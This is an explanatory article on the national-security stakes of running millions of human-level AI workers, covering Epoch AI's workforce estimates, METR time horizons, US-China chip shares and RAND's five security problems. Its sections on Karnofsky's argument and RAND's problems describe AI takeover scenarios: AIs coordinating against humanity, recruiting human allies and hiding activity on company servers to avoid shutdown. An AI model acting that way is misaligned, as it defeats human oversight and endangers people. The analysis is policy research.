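# National security and a workforce of human-level AI systems

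## What a workforce of human-level AI systems would be

A workforce of human-level AI systems is a hypothetical group of thousands or millions of computer programs doing the research, programming, analysis and office work that people now do on computers. The idea interests armed forces, intelligence services and economic ministries because, soldiers and weapons aside, so much of what they do is work of this kind, such as reading intercepts, planning supply convoys and patching software. Skilled people take twenty years or more to raise and educate, which has limited every government so far. A state or company that could add a million skilled workers by switching on a data center would no longer face that limit.

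Human-level AI here means an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Policy papers usually speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but the threshold varies between writers. Second Thoughts' essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (May 2025) defines AGI as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) defines it more vaguely, as AI that can learn and reason like a human. Such vagueness leaves room for dispute over whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle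 test on which Astra had scored 99.9% in its most favourable set-up, replied that mastering closed puzzles does not prove general intelligence. Most of the security questions arise well short of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever copies the weights can run the model. The computing power used to run a model is called inference compute, which is separate from the computing power used to train it. Engineers count a model's output in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. For example, an agent asked to find out why a payroll program crashes might open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and try again.

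An AI worker is one running copy of a model doing tasks that a person would otherwise do. It may produce more or less than one employee, so estimates of the workforce's size use a different unit, the human-equivalent worker. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do.

### How AI workers differ from human ones

The first difference is how the workers are produced. An army that wants a second good analyst has to train a second person, whereas a developer trains a model once, over months and at great expense, and can then add workers by copying a file and supplying the chips to run each copy. The supply of workers no longer depends on schools, birth rates or immigration. Some of the protection that dependence gave is also lost, because a spy who steals the model's weights gets the results of all its training, though his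 government still needs chips to use them.

The copies also work quickly and at the same time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and look up less along the way. But more copies help only when the work can be divided. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand copies could finish them all in an hour or less. Extra copies help little with debugging a complicated system, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

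Learning also spreads differently in an AI workforce. If one human officer works out how to spot a new kind of forged document, the others have to read her memo or take her course. A running copy of a model does not usually change its weights as it works, so its discoveries stay in its notes at first. The developer can then share them with the whole workforce by passing the notes to every other copy, or by training the lesson into the next version and replacing the weights everywhere.

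It has the same faults as well. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, give some idea of how strong this effect is. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run were a coin toss, the agent would fail all six on only about one task in 64. A manager who put a hundred copies of GPT-5 on one of the tasks it always failed would most likely get a hundred failures, whereas a hundred human programmers would probably include somebody who could solve it. Similarly, an enemy who finds a trick that fools one copy has a fair chance of fooling all of them with it.

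Finally, the number of AI workers depends on chips and electricity. Each running copy uses a chip's memory and processing time, and the building that houses the chip draws power. Chips are already in short supply. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI estimated trends in the world's inference capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, they found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

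### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that numbers alone would be enough to make AI dangerous. It assumes AI that can do roughly what a human working remotely can do and no more, whereas much of the older writing about dangerous AI assumes superintelligence, a machine that outwits everyone.

The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated that training a human-level system would take roughly 10³⁰ operations and running one copy would take roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year. Dividing the training total by this figure gives about 300 million, so whoever trained the first such system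 could then use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for a year.

Karnofsky put this workforce at more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He regarded it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could also research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

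This estimate is calculated from assumed inputs, which could be badly wrong. But even if a useful worker needed a hundred times more computing power than Cotra's figure, perhaps because it had to reason at length before each step, the estimate would be three million workers, which is still on the scale of the entire US military.

Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, and he left for later the question of why they would try. To the objection that people could switch off the servers, he answered that the AIs might recruit human allies, rent property through them, or hide their real activity on a company's machines. A planner can doubt all of this and still be troubled by the number of AIs, because three hundred million obedient workers serving one government would also upset the balance of power.

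Karnofsky's argument largely leaves out geopolitics. He imagines a company that finishes its model and sets the copies to work on research and trading. At 2021 prices, about a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost some $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices fall, but a government would fund or closely supervise any project near that size. Rival governments would know it was coming years in advance. They would compete for chips, minerals and engineers, and a government that expected to lose might steal the weights or sabotage the data centres. Once the system worked, its owner would not know how long the lead would last, perhaps only six months or two years, and would have strong reasons to use the first copies for weapons research, surveillance or building a still better AI before using them for medicine. The runner-up would rush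 to build its own system and probably test it less.

None of this refutes Karnofsky, and it makes one step of his scenario easier. His AIs have to acquire a secure headquarters by stealth, but a frightened government might build them one, underground and with its own power supply.

The reply is a stronger objection to the assumed speed. A manager at a trading firm who arrived on Monday to find a million new staff would have no job descriptions or chain of command for them, and many of their tasks would have to happen in a particular order. If such a workforce designed a new drug by Friday, someone would still have to make it, test it on patients and get it approved. Some work, perhaps including scientific research, breaks into pieces that need less management. AI supervisors might handle part of the rest, and organisations that had used weaker systems for years would be better prepared. Even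 so, the calculation supports only the claim that there would be three hundred million workers, not that they would produce three hundred million workers' worth of results.

### A country in a datacenter

The best-known image of such a workforce is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models. The essay describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote employee can, and works alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, separately or in teams, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such systems would be well above human level, so Amodei's conclusions about them do not automatically apply to a workforce of merely competent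 ones.

Amodei's 2024 essay is mostly about the benefits of AI, but its most useful passage for a planner is about the limits of intelligence. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots do not help. He thinks people should ask in the same way how much extra intelligence helps. Cells grow at their own pace however clever the biologist is, and physicists who need data from a bigger accelerator cannot get it by reasoning. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and the behaviour of governments also slow progress, and physics sets limits too. He expects these obstacles to constrain AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways round many of them.

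In January 2026, Amodei turned the phrase into a thought experiment in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Each of them is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He then asks what should worry the national security advisor of a major state.

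Amodei lists five ways the country could be dangerous. It might have hostile aims of its own. It might follow orders as mercenaries do, and terrorists might hire some of them. A dictator or a company might have built it to dominate everyone else. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth. Or it might cause change so fast that it is destabilising. He suggests that a competent official would probably report "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

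The figure of 50 million is an assumption, which Amodei introduces with the word "say". The ten-to-one advantage appears in the same sentence as his claim that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than people. *Fortune*'s headline for *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) left out some of this context, stating that every AI cluster "will have" the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates. Amodei disclaims certainty "or even likelihood", and he allows that powerful AI could be one or two years off or considerably further. The country metaphor also suggests a government and, in a crisis, something like a single will, which millions of copies rented out to thousands of customers need not have. Whether those copies would act together is one of the main things a security advisor would want to find out.

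Amodei also has a financial interest in his warning. Saying that his company's product may soon rival a state advertises the product, and Quartz remarked when the essay appeared that he was speaking from a podium built out of venture capital. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions. However, Amodei also asks for government regulation of his own industry, which someone trying to sell a product would not obviously want. The five questions are good regardless of his interest, but that interest is a reason to be more suspicious of the dates he gives.

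### How near current systems are

The most widely cited measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times paid professionals, mostly with several years' experience, on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human times. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

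The result measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended, though even AI companies blur the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR had measured success on tasks that would take a person that long. It had also warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours.

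METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

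The headline figures usually refer to 50% success, and few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. The horizon is much shorter at 80% success. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's evaluation, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR first estimated 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Those values are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its method the following month.

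How much an agent's errors matter depends on how hard its work is to check. A manager can run tests on a program and let the agent try again if it fails. An intelligence assessment has no such test, so a skilled person has to read it. Errors also compound over a project. If a project has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about one time in three. At 50% per step, it succeeds about one time in thirty.

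METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate jobs. Its human testers start each task without context, as a new hire would, whereas an experienced employee knows the project. Its tasks are nearly all technical, and they are cleaner than ordinary work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI point to much shorter horizons on real work. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He makes little use of Anthropic data, because the company has not published comparable detail. AI agents are also still little used outside software. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the actions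 that agents took with tools through Anthropic's public service, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Anthropic has the nearest thing to an AI workforce that anyone has publicly counted. According to company figures reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month, nearly 400 a second, so software must be doing most of the screening. About one action in 47,000 was blocked, or more than 20,000 in total.

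These are the company's own counts of running agents, and they do not show how many human workers the agents are equivalent to. Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* explains that this means Claude completes most of the tasks from high-level prompts while people supervise. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area the company measured.

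In an outside check that followed in November, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times in the passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of what might slow development down, and McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

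## How many AI workers could be run: Epoch AI's estimate

The size of an AI workforce comes from one division:

population = available inference compute ÷ compute per worker

If a company's chips can do 1,000 units of computing a day and each worker needs 10 units, the company can run 100 workers. It can double that number by buying twice as many chips or by halving the computing each worker needs. Karnofsky's figure of three hundred million came from the same division, using assumed values for both the total computing and the computing per worker.

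In October 2025, Epoch AI applied this division to OpenAI and GPT-5, estimating how many human-equivalent workers the company could deploy on tasks the model could already do. Its median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million, and it called the calculation speculative. Because the top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, the steps of the calculation matter more than the result.

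### From chips to tokens

Engineers count computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. They compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), one of Google's TPUv7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an Nvidia H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

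Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run finished models. An H100 can theoretically do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so 480,000 of them would do about 8 × 10²⁵ in a day at that rate. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI gets between 5% and 30% of the theoretical figure, which gives around 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

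A model does about two operations (FLOP) per token for each of its active parameters, the weights it uses to produce that token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by this figure gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its growth rate, it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Outside developers whose software uses OpenAI's models might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

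The two methods agree, which is encouraging because one starts from hardware and the other from customers. Epoch AI also compared its result with Google, whose models were processing around 35 trillion tokens a day. This comparison is less useful because Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) later acknowledged. If Google's models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they were writing only about 4 trillion a day.

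### From tokens to workers

To work out how many tokens a person produces in a day's work, Epoch AI used an estimate of the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, because counting only what people say and write would miss most of their thinking. Over eight hours, that comes to around 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This answer would be right if a GPT-5 token accomplished as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted that it did, and made a second estimate using METR's tests. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would supply only 2.4 to 24 million workers. On these tasks, GPT-5 therefore uses between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as Epoch AI assumes a person does.

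Software work may use an unusually large number of tokens. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed figure suggests, so the same chips could run more translators than programmers. Epoch AI therefore combined the two yardsticks to reach its estimate of 7 million AI workers, compared with 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer. The estimate implies that each AI worker uses about 2.7 million tokens a day.

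Some companies already give their engineers this many tokens. According to reports cited by Epoch AI in May 2026, Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If all these tokens became useful labour at METR's rates, each of these engineers would have gained the equivalent of between half a colleague and six colleagues. The true figure is probably towards the low end, because agents sometimes write long programs that nobody uses.

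An older method is based on how much computing a human brain does, rather than on tokens. A common estimate, from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A brain running all day would then need about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers, 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median. Part of the gap arises because the brain method assumes each worker thinks for 24 hours a day, while the token method assumes eight. Using eight hours for both triples the brain-based figure and narrows the gap to a factor of about 20.

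The rest of the gap comes from not knowing how much computing the brain does. Using Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which he took from Cotra, would raise the estimate of 100,000 to a million. The token method is better here because it is based on measurements of existing models doing jobs that people have timed. The brain method is a guess about how efficient a machine as capable as a person would be, and it can't be checked because nobody has built such a machine.

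### Two earlier counts

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy made a similar calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He had no figure for OpenAI's inference chips, so, like Karnofsky, he assumed that OpenAI would reuse the machines that had trained the model. He estimated that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, those machines could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that each worker would use 10 tokens a second, which gave 300,000 workers.

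He then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take a hundred times more computing, but running the model would take only ten times more per token. The population would therefore grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made more aggressive assumptions in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the cost of a token to stay roughly flat because better algorithms would cancel out the growth in model size, noting that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release. He also assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at only 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of the speed Epoch AI assumed, which by itself makes the estimated workforce five times larger. He estimated that there would be perhaps 100 million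 human-equivalents by the time AGI arrived, which he expected in about 2027.

Davidson's estimate of 3 million for GPT-5 is close to Epoch AI's 7 million mostly by luck. His method implies that a GPT-5 token takes 10¹³ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 17 to 100 times lower, and below even Davidson's figure for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner was more accurate about compute per token. Neither of them accounted for how many tokens a model would use thinking before it finished a job, and METR's tests suggest that this uses up much of the saving from lower compute per token.

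### What the count leaves out

The figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees, because the model fails at many tasks however much computing it uses. Most jobs include a few of these tasks. If an agent can do nine-tenths of a procurement officer's work but cannot tell when a supplier is lying, the ministry still needs a procurement officer. It may need fewer of them, but that depends on how the work can be divided, which the token count doesn't measure.

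Unreliability also lowers the number. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its attempts, and someone can easily tell which ones succeeded. Each finished job then takes two attempts on average, so 7 million workers do only as much as 3.5 million reliable ones. This is the optimistic case, because GPT-5 failed some tasks every time METR tried it, and further attempts at those would only have wasted computing time.

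Supervision could also be a constraint. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. If all of them stopped their own work to check OpenAI's AI workers, each would have 700 to supervise. A government could find more supervisors, but it would be taking them from the skilled work it wanted the AI workers to help with.

The count also leaves out memory. An agent working through a long job has to keep its earlier reading and notes in memory, and the chips must fetch this material again for every new token. In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled how much the world's newest Nvidia systems, the GB200 and GB300, could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is about as capable as GPT-5. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they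 could write only 500 million. The same chips can therefore support forty times as many workers answering short questions as workers reading long case files, and a government would probably need a lot of workers for long files.

### Counting again with newer chip data

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 390,000 a year earlier. The estimate is fairly reliable by the field's standards because OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centers draw. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference.

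Scaling the worker population with the number of chips gives a rough update. In the October 2025 calculation, 480,000 inference chips supported 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100-equivalent. If half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had been running workers of the same kind, they would have supported about 13 million. The table applies this rate to the five companies that Epoch AI covers. The chip figures are Epoch AI's. The last column scales the original estimate of 7 million and carries over all of its uncertainty.

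| Company | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | AI workers, if half the chips run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 million |

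Companies choose what share of their chips to use for running AI workers, and their choices differ. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and Claude's work inside the company, some of which is also the labour of AI workers. In an emergency, a government could order a company to stop training and use every chip to run workers. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would then have supported about 25 million workers instead of 13 million, but this would have delayed its next model.

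H100-equivalents probably understate how fast the potential workforce is growing, because they measure arithmetic. Long agent tasks depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which have improved faster. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (iXBT, 2026), Epoch AI's model predicts that one GB300 can do as much of this work as eight H200s, the chip of the previous generation. But when Epoch AI checked the model against a real system, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, since the step to Nvidia's next platform brings a gain of about 2.2 times.

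The Kimi figures allow a check on the scaling. At 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could run about 16 million workers with very long inputs, or about 190 million with the 25,000-token inputs typical of AI programming. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Scaling by H100-equivalents gives an estimate of nearly 120 million workers for the same chips, which is within that range. Both methods assume the same number of tokens per worker, so their agreement supports the chip calculations but doesn't make the comparison with humans any less doubtful.

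OpenAI could run many more AI workers at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that imply OpenAI will then have about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. If it used half of that for inference, it could run about 50 million GPT-5-class workers. This equals the population of Amodei's imaginary country, but the workers would be considerably less capable than its inhabitants.

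OpenAI would be unlikely to use the chips that way, because it now has better models that cost more to run. It charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and about $30 for GPT-5.5, its model of April 2026. If the difference reflects computing costs, and the newer model needs as many tokens for each job, the same chips could run about 17 million better workers instead of 50 million. A planner has to decide which workforce is more useful, and the larger one may well be more useful for translating routine documents.

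### A state that takes 5%

A state that commandeered 5% of the capacity in the October 2025 estimate would get 350,000 AI workers. Across Epoch AI's interval, the same share would give it between 20,000 and 15 million.

Suppose the state has seized an archive that would take people 10 million hours to read. If each AI worker does eight hours of human work every 24 hours, 350,000 workers would finish in less than four days. With 20,000 it would take two months, and with 15 million it would take two hours. An official who plans around 350,000 might be badly wrong in either direction, so it would be sensible to check first whether the plan still works with 20,000.

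The whole workforce would need 5% of OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips, or 24,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the workforce would use less than 2% of that site's capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at a single location by the end of 2028.

A rich government could buy this capacity instead of seizing it. At GPT-5's list price, the tokens for 350,000 workers would cost about $9.5 million a day, or roughly $3.5 billion a year. Seizure becomes relevant if the company refuses to sell or if there are no spare chips to rent. There are already almost none. Anthropic reports that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available computing power, so a government that wanted capacity immediately would be taking it from existing customers.

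The state would also need a model to run. Getting one of roughly GPT-5's quality is no longer very difficult, since anyone with the chips to run Kimi K2.6 can download its weights. To get a model as good as the latest ones, the state would need one of a few companies to cooperate, or it would have to steal the model through espionage.

### American and Chinese shares

Comparing two countries' AI workforces is in one way easier than estimating the size of either. The most uncertain part of Epoch AI's estimate is the number of tokens that match a day of human work. If that number is wrong by a factor of ten, both workforce estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, but their ratio does not change. That ratio therefore roughly equals the ratio of the two countries' shares of chips.

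Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Google alone held about a quarter, so it could run almost five times as many AI workers as all of China's companies combined.

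Worldwide chip sales through the end of 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If the five American companies and the Chinese companies each used half their chips for AI workers as efficient as GPT-5, the American companies could run about 100 million workers and the Chinese companies about 7 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

The 5% figure excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total. Including smuggled chips brings that total to between 1.7 and 2 million H100-equivalents and cuts the American lead to seven or eight to one. If they did nothing else, the smuggled chips could run nearly 10 million workers, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all of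 OpenAI in October 2025.

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which the ownership figures do not include. There is no public official figure that could be used to correct them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate.

Other factors could widen the gap again. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power when measured by rated chip speed, but Epoch AI warns that its chips' real performance may not match their ratings. Long tasks also depend heavily on memory, so a country with older chips has a smaller share of the world's agents than of the world's H100-equivalents. Efficient software would help China narrow the gap. If its engineers could do the same work with half the computing power, an eight-to-one disadvantage in chips would become a four-to-one disadvantage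 in workers.

Owning chips is also different from controlling them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and American companies own data centers in other countries, whose governments could cut the power or send in the police. The United States has an advantage in location too, with more than 70% of the world's AI computing power on its soil and a growing share, according to Epoch AI estimates in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

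But most of those chips are used for other things, such as choosing advertisements and answering customers' questions. In a crisis, the size of each government's AI workforce would depend on how many chips it could redirect. The US government would have about 10 million AI workers if it obtained 5% of the five companies' chips, and the Chinese government would have between 12 and 15 million if it obtained half of China's, including the smuggled ones.

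## One million programmers: RAND's five security problems

In March 2025, Jim Mitre asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could produce, "at the touch of a button", the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he warned that such a workforce could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace.

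No government could hire a million people this good. If the world has 30 million programmers, the top 1% is only 300,000 people, and nearly all of them already have jobs. Finding the chips to run a million AI programmers would be easier. At about 15 workers of GPT-5's quality per H100-equivalent, they would need about 67,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Programmers as good as Mitre's would probably each need more computing power, but even with ten times as much, they would all fit in that one site. A company with a good enough model could therefore run them all on machines it already had, without first building a new data center that its rivals would see.

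Mitre based his testimony on a paper he had published a month earlier with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. They argue that AGI poses five hard problems for national security. It could give one country a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power between countries, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own against human wishes, or make rivals more likely to fight while they race to build it. Mitre uses AGI to mean AI of human-level or superhuman intelligence across many cognitive tasks. That definition covers a wide range of systems, and a government would prepare differently for a million competent programmers than for one machine that could outthink everybody.

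### How far each problem depends on numbers

Mitre's example of a decisive weapon is an AI that finds and exploits flaws in an enemy's computers so well that the enemy can no longer strike back through cyberspace. Having many copies of the AI would help a great deal, because each could search a different program. The attacker needs flaws in thousands of programs at about the same time, since the enemy will start repairing everything once the first attack lands. Each copy would have to be very good at hacking, but no better than the best human hackers. The defender's own AI workers could look for the same flaws and write repairs, but a water company with two technicians may still take weeks to install a patch that an AI wrote in an hour.

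An enemy's nuclear weapons are much harder to disable. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find and destroy every submarine, bomber and mobile launcher at nearly the same moment, which takes thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If an attack has 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable, and failures are independent, it works only about 37% of the time. For it to work 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. The defender can also put out decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves by tossing coins, whose results no amount of intelligence can predict.

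LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the most important strategic question is whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that it does not, neither a million programmers nor a single brilliant machine would give its owner a safe way to attack a nuclear power. But he concedes that an AI able to disable an enemy's communications and sensors and fix the flaws in its owner's systems could greatly strengthen conventional forces in the short run, before defenders have adapted.

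The balance of national power depends most directly on the number of workers. Mitre points to the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. An army that gave every battalion fifty competent AI staff officers might gain more than an army with one brilliant AI at headquarters. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes how an early economic lead might become permanent if a country uses its AI widely, reinvests the gains in better AI, and pulls further ahead each time.

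But even a large economic lead has limited military use against a nuclear power. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. The same would apply to a nuclear-armed country whose rival had used AI to become ten times richer. However, great powers also compete for trade, allies and influence over countries without nuclear weapons, and wealth and better equipment still help in that competition. Fearon mentions that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

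The danger from non-experts depends much less on how many AI workers a government or company can run than on how many people can use the model and how much it knows. Mitre describes an AI that acts as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step of building a weapon to someone who could not have worked it out alone, and one copy is enough to teach one person. Fearon observes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. A larger workforce would help a criminal who writes malicious software, because the copies could do that work themselves. It would help less with a chemical weapon, since somebody still has to obtain the materials, make the agent in quantity and deliver it without the police noticing. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove some of these difficulties.

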